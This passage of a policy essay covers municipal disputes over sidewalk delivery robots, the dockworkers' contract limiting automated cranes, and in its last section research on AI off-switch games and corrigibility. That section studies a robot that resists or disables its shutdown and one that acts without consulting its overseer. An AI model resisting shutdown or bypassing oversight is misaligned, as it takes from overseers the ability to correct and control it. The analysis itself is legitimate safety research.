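During the next three months, city staff surveyed 38 businesses, including 13 restaurants that used the robots. Those restaurants rated the robots' usefulness at 7.5 out of 10 and reported little effect on staffing, while several shops that did not use them worried about pedestrian safety and crowding. According to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*, Serve told the council that it had made 20,000 deliveries for 182 local businesses, which it equated with 20,000 fewer car trips.

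That equation overstates the robots' benefit. It holds only if every order would otherwise have travelled in its own car, but some customers would have walked to the restaurant or cooked at home, and drivers sometimes carry several orders at once. The staff's survey was also incomplete because it covered businesses' views of the robots but not those of people who use wheelchairs, although access had been among the council's first concerns.

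On 14 July the council declined to adopt a moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a pilot programme. Kassakhian, by then mayor, and Gharpetian voted against it. Kassakhian accepted that the robots were useful in some ways, but he thought that discouraging people from going out to pick up a meal was taking society in the wrong direction. This objection would apply even to a robot that never touched anyone, so it could not be refuted with collision statistics. Some of his colleagues cared more about reducing car traffic.

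The council adopted the one-year pilot on 22 September, again over both men's opposition, as Butcher reported in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. Once they sign agreements with the city, two operators may run 30 robots each, up from the 25 that city staff had recommended. The agreements allow cancellation for cause or for "convenience", with 30 days' notice. The second ground matters here because it lets the city end a service that has broken no rule, though 30 days is much too long to wait when a fault is dangerous.

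By the end of September, Glendale had not suspended any robot service and had none to restore. Nearby Long Beach stopped Serve's robots without a council vote. City staff told the company in April that it needed a business licence, although the city had no licensing process for automated deliveries, according to the Long Beach Post. Serve complied, and its return depended on the city writing rules. Officials had in effect imposed the pause that Glendale's council only discussed, without having to say whether delivery robots were a good idea.

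### Chicago's pilot

In 2022, before delivery robots arrived in Chicago, the City Council passed an ordinance that forbids them on sidewalks unless the operator has a permit. The city's business and transportation departments manage the permits and set the zones. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* gave the pilot's purpose as finding out whether robots could work safely and effectively "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Coco Robotics received a licence in November 2024, and Serve joined in September 2025. The pilot will expire in May 2027 unless the council ends it sooner or extends it.

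Because of this end date, Chicago's robots would have to stop if the council deadlocked, so the companies are the ones who need to assemble a majority. In Glendale before the pilot, by contrast, robots kept running while council members argued.

Many residents did not want to wait until 2027. Josh Robertson, a North Side resident, started a petition in the autumn of 2025 to pause the programme. It asks the two departments to release their findings on safety and on compliance with the Americans with Disabilities Act, the federal disability access law. It also asks the city to hold a public hearing to evaluate those findings and the effect on local jobs, and to "set clear rules" (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). These conditions for resuming the programme are much easier to meet than the guarantee of lawful driving that Austin's school district demanded from Waymo, because the city could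 satisfy all of them itself. The petition had about 800 signatures that November and more than 4,600 by October 2026, but the city has not paused the programme.

The two sources of evidence about harm are hard to reconcile. *Make Room for Robots*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by mid-April 2026 more than a quarter of the 4,300 signatories, or over a thousand people, had also submitted incident reports, which included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs and strollers. The companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

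Neither count is reliable. The petition attracts people who are already annoyed, and some used the incident field to express general worries, such as concerns about privacy. The companies choose what to report and have an interest in a low number. One man said he had tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches. Serve said he had walked away without visible marks, but it later processed a claim on his behalf. An independent count of injuries and obstructions per mile would be better evidence than either side's figures, and the city departments that run the pilot are well placed to make one.

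On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town, and two days later a Coco robot hit another shelter on the North Side. Neither crash was disputed, and nobody was hurt. Coco said this was its first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries, a figure that covers much more than its Chicago deliveries. The companies had to pay for the repairs. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what worked and what needed improvement.

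The crashes were faults that engineers can be expected to reduce. The same is true of the sidewalk crowding on 31 August. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that several Coco robots rerouted at once after what the company called a deployment error. But better software would not satisfy someone who believes, as the petition also says, that "Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots".

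A field study from Seoul suggests that delivery robots burden pedestrians and workers in ways that incident reports tend to miss. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours in two districts where the robots had operated for at least 18 months. They found that pedestrians routinely gave way to the robots, a pattern they call "robot privilege". A trip on which forty people had to step aside would still count as a successful delivery with no incidents. They also found workers who discreetly followed the robots to sort out problems, and shop staff who had to carry orders outside and load them, which human couriers had done themselves. The Seoul projects had state support and may have needed more helpers than Chicago's.

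#### The 1st Ward

Daniel La Spata, the alderman for Chicago's 1st Ward, acted on his constituents' objections. Early in 2026 he held a community meeting with both companies, then surveyed residents about letting the robots expand further into the ward. Futurism's *You've Been Served* reports that about 500 people responded and 83.7 per cent strongly disagreed with allowing it. In February he announced that neither company would expand further in the ward, but that he would not ask Coco to leave the small area where it already worked, according to the 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026).

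La Spata's decision limited growth but did not suspend any existing service. The ordinance puts city departments in charge of permits, so the legal basis for his refusal is probably Chicago's custom of deferring to aldermen about their own wards. He relied mainly on what residents had told him. The ward has roughly 50,000 people, so about one in a hundred responded, and those who dislike robots had more reason to do so. But the margin was so wide that a fair amount of bias probably would not change the result. La Spata accepted that deliveries add to congestion and said the city should look for other small vehicles to make them, which suggests that safer robots alone might not change his mind.

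Other wards had different experiences. Bill Conway, whose West Side ward was the testing ground for the robots, said he had received only a handful of questions from residents, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*. Deciding ward by ward can respect such differences, but it leaves companies with different rules in different parts of the city.

The companies argue for staying mostly on the grounds that their robots reduce traffic. Serve says its robots make streets safer and cut congestion and emissions by replacing two-ton cars. Representatives of Serve and Coco told Culver City that robots can reduce emissions from local deliveries by an average of 16 per cent, according to the city's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026). This is a company estimate, but it is more believable than a claim that every delivery saves a car trip. After the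 bus-shelter crashes, La Spata asked what Chicago's residents gain. Measuring how many car trips the robots replace during the pilot could answer that question.

By the end of 2026 the companies were still growing but faced more opposition in court. Two class actions accuse them of using the robots' cameras to collect people's facial and hand data without the consent Illinois law requires. Both companies deny it, CBS News reports in *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. In Los Angeles, Serve gave footage from one of its robots to police in 2023, according to 404 Media, so residents have some reason to ask who else might see what the cameras record.

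In December Serve expanded to three neighbourhoods on the South Side with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Expanding five months before the deadline makes it harder for the council to end the pilot, since each restaurant that comes to rely on the robots is likely to ask its alderman for an extension.

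### Publicity, evidence and elections

People who distrust such decisions argue that politicians respond to viral videos without waiting for evidence, and that the next election undoes whatever they decide. New York fits this description well. The police dropped Digidog after a few deployments and a public outcry, then brought it back after a change of mayor. No evaluation justified either change. San Francisco reversed its own decision faster, without an election.

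Glendale and Chicago fit it less well. Glendale's council considered a motion for a moratorium amid plenty of press attention, but asked for more information and then chose to regulate. In Chicago, La Spata refused the expansion about six weeks before the bus-shelter crashes, and when videos of those crashes spread, the city let the pilot continue. The press exaggerated what the cities had done. The Los Angeles Times announced a moratorium that Glendale had never adopted and wrote that Chicago had banned the robots' expansion, when one alderman had refused it in one ward.

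The reply to the objection is that evidence can't settle these disputes on its own. Even if everyone agreed on how many car trips the robots save and how many wheelchair users they delay, people would still disagree about how many saved trips justify delaying one wheelchair user. Engineers are no more entitled to decide that than bus drivers are, and companies are less entitled because they profit from a particular answer. It makes sense to leave such judgements to officials whom voters can remove. On this view, a reversal after an election may show that the system is working. Pusic and Garon note that Adams owed his election partly to concern about crime, so his voters may well have wanted a police force with more equipment.

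That reply is sound on questions of value, but it gives elected bodies no special standing on questions of fact. Testing should settle whether a robot can detect a glass wall, and a council that stops a fleet "for safety" without looking at collision rates deserves the criticism. Even on values, elected bodies' decisions about robots reflect voters' views only loosely. New Yorkers chose a mayor for his views on crime, housing, schools and much else, and few can have based their vote on the robot dog. The people who contact a council between elections are also unrepresentative. Fewer than one in five hundred Chicago residents have signed that city's petition.

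Majorities can also be wrong about a minority's interests. Wheelchair users are few, and in both cities they depend on sidewalks more than most voters do. If a popular delivery service blocks their ramps, an elected council may be slow to act, which is why disability law gives them rights that don't depend on winning a vote. Tenants of public housing might make a similar argument about police robots.

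Councils may also have a financial interest. Los Angeles is considering a charge for each robot trip instead of a flat fee, and a Glendale council member suggested that the city take a share of the companies' revenue. Such fees can pay for inspections and repairs, but a city that earns money from each delivery is less independent of the companies it has to judge. A city that runs its own police robots has a similar conflict of interest because it has to judge its own conduct.

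The case for letting elected bodies override decisions about robots in public places seems strong when the objection concerns purpose or the use of shared space, and weak when it concerns technical performance. Most real disputes involve both, so the procedure matters a great deal. *Make Room for Robots* argues against blanket bans, partly because "robot" covers very different machines and partly because cities can already use permits to require incident reports, accessibility audits and limits on data. These conditions would have improved every decision described here. An end date like Chicago's forces a council to reconsider, and Glendale's notice period gives companies some protection against sudden reversals. A civic board that could impose a time-limited hold would be another way to allow time for gathering evidence.

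None of this helps a city that lacks the power to intervene, as Austin did with Waymo. In Pennsylvania, a 2020 law gives the state's transportation department authority over delivery robots and bars cities from adding licensing requirements, although cities may restrict robots that pose a safety hazard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A critic in Philadelphia has argued that the robots are a hazard on crowded sidewalks. He may be right, but the law also gives people with other objections a reason to present them as safety concerns. A council would then debate collision risks when its residents really disagree about whether the robots belong there.

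Delivery drivers had the least say in any of these decisions. Petitioners in Chicago asked the city to examine the effect on local jobs, and Glendale's council members raised it too, but when Glendale's staff surveyed restaurants, they asked about the restaurants' own workers. When Brotman called replacing a delivery driver with a robot "a good thing", he was thinking of traffic. The drivers could vote in the next election, but they had no agreement with the companies that would have let them refuse the robots.

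## Port cranes and the dockworkers' contract

Unlike delivery drivers, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a contract that limits what container cranes may do without a person and sets a minimum number of operators for some cranes. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), negotiated it with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The current contract runs to 30 September 2030.

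The dispute behind the contract was about reallocation. The union objected to cranes that worked as intended, because they took over stacking that its members used to do. Most of the contract's rules apply before an employer buys a machine, whereas the disputes in Austin, New York and Glendale were about robots already in use.

### How a crane shares the work

When a ship docks, a ship-to-shore crane lifts its containers onto the quay. Vehicles take them to a yard, where another crane stacks them for collection by truck or train. The two sides fought mainly over one kind of yard crane, the rail-mounted gantry crane, which straddles the stacks and runs on rails.

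An operator in a cab steers every lift on a conventional crane, while software controls most of each lift on a semi-automated one. The ILA describes a crane that picks up, carries and stacks containers with nobody involved. An operator takes over only for the last six feet when the crane lowers a container onto a truck. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes a similar handover for "the final inches". People probably keep this part of the job because trucks never park in quite the same place and have drivers nearby.

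The ILA says that 95 per cent of the crane's work is automated, but employment depends more on how many cranes each operator serves. The Journal of Commerce (2024) reports that operators work from offices and that one person can run several cranes at a time. If each crane needed a person for a twentieth of the time, one operator could in theory serve twenty, though in practice some trucks would arrive together and have to wait. Staffing rules therefore affect jobs more directly than limits on crane automation.

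### From the strike to the agreement

The ILA went on strike from 1 to 3 October 2024. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) put the number of strikers at 45,000, although USMX (2024) counted only 25,000 ILA employees. The union suspended the strike when employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. But the strike could resume if the two sides didn't settle the question of automation by 15 January.

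Talks broke down in November. USMX (2024) accused the union of trying to restrict technology that some ports had used for nearly two decades. The ILA (2024) replied that employers had promised to leave semi-automation off the table and then proposed it. Part of the dispute was over whether to call these cranes "modernisation", as the employers did, or "automation", as the union did. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union. gCaptain's *Trump Backs Longshoremen in Port Automation Dispute as January Strike Deadline Looms* reports that he wrote that the money saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" to workers.

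The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 8 January 2025. On 25 February nearly 99 per cent of the ILA members who voted approved it, according to the ILA (2025).

### What the contract bars and what it leaves to bargaining

USMX's *Master Contract* bars employers from developing fully automated terminals or using fully automated container-handling equipment, and it bars all ports from using remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so it still allows a yard crane that works alone until the last six feet. SupplyChainBrain reports that the union says it had already won a ban on full automation in 2018, so the rules for partly automated machines are the more important part of the new deal.

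Yard cranes already in use keep their existing staffing. Employers may run new ones remotely, but an ILA-represented operator must control the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo when the crane is serving a ship or a truck. Each new crane must have at least one operator whenever ship and gate work happen at the same time. When there is only ship work, local negotiators set the number, and the national union and USMX must both approve it. These terms return some movements from software to people. According to an appendix, this is practical because skilled operators with cameras and anti-sway controls can place containers with two-inch gaps.

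The contract also commits employers to protect the existing workforce until 2030, but its automation terms do not guarantee a total number of jobs at any port.

An employer must notify the union in writing before buying any other new technology. The notice must describe the expected effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity, the proposed staffing, and any new work. If the two sides disagree, the dispute moves through these stages.

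| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Local talks | The employer and the local unions | 120 days |
| National committee | Three members from each side | 30 days |
| Referral | The dispute goes to an arbitrator | 30 days |
| Award | The arbitrator, whose decision is binding | 30 days after the arbitration ends |

Both sides must agree to extend these limits, so the union could delay a machine for about seven months plus the length of the arbitration. Employers may demonstrate the technology for up to about 30 days during the local talks. A minor change that does not affect jobs or hours can skip the procedure if the committee's two co-chairs agree.

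### How far the union's authority goes

The union cannot veto most machines. It can reject an employer's staffing plan, but an arbitrator can then impose one. The contract sends all unresolved "issues" to arbitration but does not specify whether an arbitrator could refuse a machine altogether or only decide how many people should run it. The union has a veto only over lifting the two outright bans, which employers cannot do before 2030 without its signature.

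Once a crane is running, these terms give a dockworker no right to switch it off because he thinks it takes too much work from people. Federal labour law protects workers who stop in good faith because conditions are abnormally dangerous, but that protection does not extend to lost jobs. The contract also forbids strikes during its term, with a few exceptions.

One of those exceptions concerns automation. The ILA can request an audit of new technology by an outside auditor whom both sides choose. If the audit finds that a terminal broke the automation rules, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day into a local dockworkers' benefit fund. For a terminal that handles 775,000 containers a year, this is less than five dollars a container. But if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which is a much more serious threat. The union may also refuse to work for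 an employer that defies a final ruling on a grievance.

In practice, the union can suspend a crane that cannot run without its members, but only if an employer has broken the agreement. The crane's effect on jobs is not sufficient grounds. An individual operator does not have this power, whereas European Union law protects some workers who personally override an automated decision.

### The cranes in Norfolk

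A dispute over the contract began in April 2025, a month after the parties signed it, when ILA members found new semi-automated cranes going up at Norfolk International Terminals in Virginia. The union said it had received no notice, according to Virginia Mercury's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025).

Virginia International Terminals, which runs the port's daily operations and signed the dockworkers' contract, answered that the Virginia Port Authority was buying and installing the cranes. The authority had chosen the cranes but had not signed the contract. It had created the company because state law prohibits state agencies from bargaining with unions.

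The union sued the port authority and its chief executive in August 2025, accusing them of interfering with the contract. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed the union to refile. Chirls writes in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that the judge acknowledged that the cranes had been installed without consultation. The judge was probably assuming this rather than finding it as fact, because judges normally accept the plaintiff's allegations as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

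The union still has a reasonable argument against the operating company. The contract bars employers from implementing new technology before they complete the procedure, with no exception for machines that somebody else paid for. The ILA has filed grievances against the company, which would test this argument more directly than a suit against the port authority. The new cranes were standing at the terminal by late 2025, and it becomes harder for an arbitrator to treat the purchase as undecided the longer they remain there.

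### Truck drivers and the California legislature

A law could also bind port authorities and companies without unions. California's legislature tried to allocate a task this way in 2023, when it passed Assembly Bill 316. The bill would have required a trained person aboard every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds, and it had the support of the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state regulators already had enough authority over such trucks. He told the state's labour agency to work on ways to soften the effect on jobs. In 2024 he vetoed a similar measure, Assembly Bill 2286.

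The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has since moved in the opposite direction, proposing rules in April 2025 that would let companies test heavy self-driving trucks with a person aboard, then without one, and eventually put them into service.

The vetoes left the decision with the department, which regulates safety and has little reason to act on lost livelihoods. Some of the bills' supporters also doubted that the trucks were safe, and a person aboard might have prevented crashes. The drivers persuaded a majority of legislators but lost to the governor's vetoes, whereas the dockworkers did not need a governor's approval because they could close the ports.

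Congress has had a little more success by attaching a condition to funding. A federal grant programme for zero-emission port equipment pays only for machines that people operate or maintain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud*. This is a weak protection for operators, since a fully automated crane would seem to qualify if people maintain it.

### Productivity, safety and jobs

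If automated cranes moved far more cargo with fewer injuries, it would be harder to justify letting a union delay them. But GAO found too few studies and too little data to draw broad conclusions about the effects of port automation, so it relied on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and other organisations.

Most of them said that automation could increase capacity, partly because automated cranes stack containers closer together. But two terminal operators said their automated equipment was unexpectedly still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Others said rain and fog can blind a crane's sensors when a person in the cab could still see. A few American ports and operators told GAO that automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it might be due for replacement. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork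 Report* (2023) likewise found no clear proof that automation is more productive, safer or cheaper. Its conclusion on productivity is close to GAO's, though a labour centre might be expected to doubt automation.

The two reports differ on safety. GAO's interviewees generally agreed that automation can protect workers by keeping them away from heavy machines. One operator said injuries at its terminal fell from two or three a month to none in the months after it adopted automated yard cranes. The people the UCLA researchers consulted broadly agreed that automation could pose immediate safety risks. Keeping people away from moving cranes probably prevents some injuries, but a few months at one terminal are too little evidence to tell how many. The same reasoning might also support using the remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes that the contract bans.

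The figures on jobs come mostly from interested parties. *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), from the employers' group USMX, describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. It reports that after the terminal installed rail-mounted cranes, volume nearly doubled and the daily workforce rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200. A 2022 study by the Economic Roundtable, a research organisation, found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 per cent of roughly 13,000 jobs, or about 600. The West Coast dockworkers' union commissioned the study, as SupplyChainBrain notes.

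Both could be right. In the employers' example, cargo and the workforce grew at about the same rate, so each worker handled about as many containers as before. The cranes saved land rather than labour, and they created jobs only because cargo grew to fill the space. At a port where trade is flat, the same cranes could instead reduce employment. Some of the extra cargo may also have come from other ports, whose dockworkers would then have had less work.

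### Whether dockworkers should have this power

Dockworkers stand to lose more from a bad decision about cranes than almost anyone else, and they have good reason to want a say early. Once an employer has rebuilt a terminal's yard around rails and expects to wait 15 years to recover the investment, a good argument from the union will not persuade it to return to conventional cranes. Crane operators also know about problems that a sales presentation may leave out, such as fog and badly parked trucks. The contract makes an employer write down what a machine is supposed to achieve, so the audit can check whether it does. Shareholders might welcome this too, since automation seems to have fallen short of expectations at many terminals.

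The main argument against giving workers this power is that they have a large financial interest in the decision. A rule of one operator per crane protects jobs even where one person could safely run three, and importers and their customers may pay for the extra operators. The union can also harm people who have no part in the dispute. Economists expected a strike in January 2025 to start damaging the economy if it lasted much more than a week, according to ABC News' *Longshoremen reach tentative agreement with ports, shippers, averting a potential strike*. Power of this kind depends on how much disruption a group can cause, which is a poor measure of how much harm it suffers. Restaurant couriers may lose as much to robots as dockworkers lose to cranes, but nobody has offered them a committee because they cannot close a port.

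But without the union, the employers would decide, and they have a large financial interest too. They don't represent the public any better, and the public may not share in the savings from automation. S&P Global reports a warning that gains at a terminal can disappear further down the supply chain, where a container that leaves the yard sooner may have to wait somewhere else.

Neither side represents the truck drivers who collect the containers, although the drivers have a direct interest in the cranes. S&P Global notes that separating the stacking cranes from the trucks makes it less likely that heavy equipment will hit a driver. Residents near the port, who breathe the exhaust from waiting trucks, and people who might have become dockworkers in ten years also have no seat on the committee. The employer's notice must cover effects "on the terminals", so an arbitrator could decide a case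 without hearing about any of these people.

Dockworkers have a strong claim to a say over staffing, training and the pace of change, because they bear most of the burden and know a great deal about the work. Caltrans, California's transport department, also associates successful automation with early engagement, retraining and enforceable terms for the transition. Dockworkers have a weaker claim to an outright ban. If a trial showed next year that remote operation made ship-to-shore cranes safer, the ban would still stand until 2030 unless the union agreed to lift it. It would be better to send such cranes through the same arbitration as other machines and let truck drivers and residents give evidence.

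## Can a system tell that its own goal is wrong?

In all of these disputes, people raised the objection, and the machine kept working until somebody stopped it. A hospital might prefer a delivery robot that would stay off a ward at night, without being told, if its rounds were waking patients. Two arguments suggest that no automated system could perform a value-based override in the full sense. The conceptual argument is that a system that stops because its rules require it to is still applying its goal, not overriding it. The informational argument is that the system may not record the facts that make its goal wrong. Whether a machine would have the authority to make such a decision is a separate question.

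### Applying a goal or overriding it

Suppose engineers program the delivery robot to turn back whenever its microphone picks up patients stirring, and one night it detects voices and turns back. According to the conceptual argument, the engineers made the override when they decided that sleep matters more than delivering linen on time. The robot carried out their decision, just as it carries out the timetable on other nights. Adding a rule for revising the first rule would not change this, because the robot would then be applying the second rule, and it would still have no way to set aside whichever rule was at the top.

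*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of oversight that fits this picture. Its example is a software agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every message, she would gain little from the agent, but if she only reviewed its work in bulk, she would find some harms too late. The paper suggests that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, with rules, values and conditions for escalation, such as tripwires and uncertainty thresholds. She then inspects the agent's logs and revises the agenda. When the agent reaches a tripwire and hands her a message, it is following terms she set. On this account, she must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

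The conceptual argument seems right about where the standard comes from, but it depends heavily on what "goal" means. The robot that turned back did set aside its goal if that goal was the delivery round. But if the goal is everything the designers told the robot to pursue, no behaviour could count as an override, and the argument is true by definition. The argument would then also apply to people. The head nurse who bars the robot acts on values she already holds, many of which she learned from others, yet nobody would say she is merely applying her training. A defender could reply that she can doubt those values and change them. That may be a real difference between nurses and today's robots, but it is a claim about what particular machines can do, and it needs evidence.

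The argument establishes that a system cannot use its highest standard to reject that standard. How much this matters depends on how broad the standard is. A robot whose only aim is to keep to a timetable has no reason to stop for a sleeping patient, but a robot that aims to do what people want, and has only a rough estimate of what that is, might have a reason to.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot of this second kind in *The Off-Switch Game*. They were addressing the worry that a capable machine would resist shutdown, which their co-author Stuart Russell had put as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed objective can rarely achieve it while switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

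In the game, the robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the human's utility from the action, meaning how much better or worse off it leaves her, with zero for a robot that is off. The robot tries to maximize her utility but does not know U, only the probabilities of its possible values.

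A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U,0)], where E stands for the average weighted by probability. Without her, the robot can do no better than the higher of E[U], from acting, and zero, from switching itself off. The gain from deferring is:

E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0)

The gain from deferring can never be negative. Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Deferring is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The gain is 4 because she prevents a loss of 10 with probability 0.4.

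Deferring still helps a very confident robot a little. If the probability of +10 were 0.99, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. But a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, since the human's decision can't change its estimate. If the delivery robot's software treats the +10 value of a 2 a.m. round as certain, for example, a nurse's objection won't lower it.

People also make mistakes, so suppose the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example she now allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This beats acting only when e is below 0.4. A robot certain that U is +10 would get 10 − 10e by deferring, which is worse than acting if she ever errs. The worrying case is therefore a robot that is certain and a human who is fallible. Hadfield-Menell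 and colleagues point out that the robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off.

A single human error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any robot belief, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's best move. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates her preferences and the robot uses machine learning to estimate her utilities from them. In that model too, a robot facing a fallible human leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

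Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also leaves out the burden on the human of answering the robot's questions. If each question lowered the human's utility by 1, deferring in the example would be worthwhile only when e was below 0.3, and a nurse on a busy night might put the burden much higher.

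The robot in this game treats its estimate of the goal as fallible and lets somebody better informed decide, but it never concludes that its goal is wrong. According to the conceptual argument, it is still applying a goal, which is to serve the human. Even so, a hospital would get much of what it wanted from a robot that could doubt its timetable. The game is less helpful about whom the robot should serve, because it contains only one human. In Austin, a car would have kept driving during the school run if it deferred to Waymo's management, but would have stopped if it deferred to the school district.

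### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot's uncertainty also has to be about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it isn't. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants from what she does. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe course worth 1 or a risky course equally likely to be worth +2 or −50, depending on the person's values, which only she knows. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has also reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50.

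The faulty robot takes the risky course whatever the human advises, because it always calculates a higher payoff for that course. This leads to a loss of 50 in one game out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The most anyone can gain in a game is 2, so no strategy the human adopts can make the robot worth using.

An off switch does not help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 and stopping is worth 0. When the human tells it to stop, it can only interpret the instruction as one of the rare human mistakes its model allows for. The robot is uncertain about the human's values, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it assigns no uncertainty to the part of its program that contains the error.

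Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction. The human can now ask for the safe course and switch off any robot that ignores her, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can find a route around the point where the switch works, the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down when it should be working. A reward that only matches what the robot would otherwise have earned fails as soon as avoiding the switch brings a slight advantage. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem as designing a machine that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown and otherwise does its job well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can secure all the usual conditions for accepting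 correction in every environment where a machine can tamper with its rewards. It proposes separate safety objectives that always take priority over the task.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could ideally verify and that would work even if the rest of the program were badly wrong. This seems clearly right for a robot that works among patients, whose pause button should cut the motors whatever the route planner has calculated.

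The 10 per cent error rate is invented, and a test would probably catch an error as crude as a reversed sign. But an omission can do similar damage, and a test of punctuality would not reveal that a reward function has no term for patients' sleep. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI system might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

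### When each side has private information

In the original game the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Robots often have information that people lack, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can make it better not to defer. In their example, a software assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

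| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth zero. If the assistant always asks permission, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. With version 1.0, she would lose 1 on average by agreeing, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she would gain 2 on average, so she agrees. This arrangement is worth 1 overall.

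The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The user then knows that any request is about the new code, so she refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0. The expected payoff is 7/4, even though the assistant sometimes runs old code on a new machine at a loss of 1. Always deferring to the user is therefore not the best policy, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant has no interests but hers.

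The difficulty would disappear if the assistant could tell the user which code it had. She could then decide every case correctly, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. They also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely decide alone. Partial improvements in information have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the user more precise information about her own computer makes the best assistant ask less often.

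Garber and colleagues assume a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions, and they leave open how often such cases arise outside invented examples. Still, the hospital's problem has the same structure, since the nurse knows who is asleep and the robot's system has a record of what is on the trolley. The robot should tell the nurse what it is carrying, because if it only asks to come in, she may turn away antibiotics along with the sheets.

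*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. If the rack is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 on average. If a bracket is giving way, it is worth −840, mostly because the stack is likely to topple. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a bad bracket, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 49 and would let it go ahead. The robot's sensors have detected that the bracket is bad. But asking her lowers the payoff by 100, and if she treats the question as routine she will approve the retrieval anyway. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking, and it goes ahead with the retrieval.

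If the robot and the operator share a convention that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the question serves as a warning and the operator stops the retrieval. Tong suggests that designers could achieve this by making the robot's questions credible as warnings, or by keeping them rare enough to be informative. Here the robot has the crucial information about harm and the operator lacks it, the reverse of the assumption behind the informational argument. A robot can also ask without being uncertain about its goal. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), whose interface Tong adapts, the robot learns from its rewards when to ask.

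### Two runs with the same record

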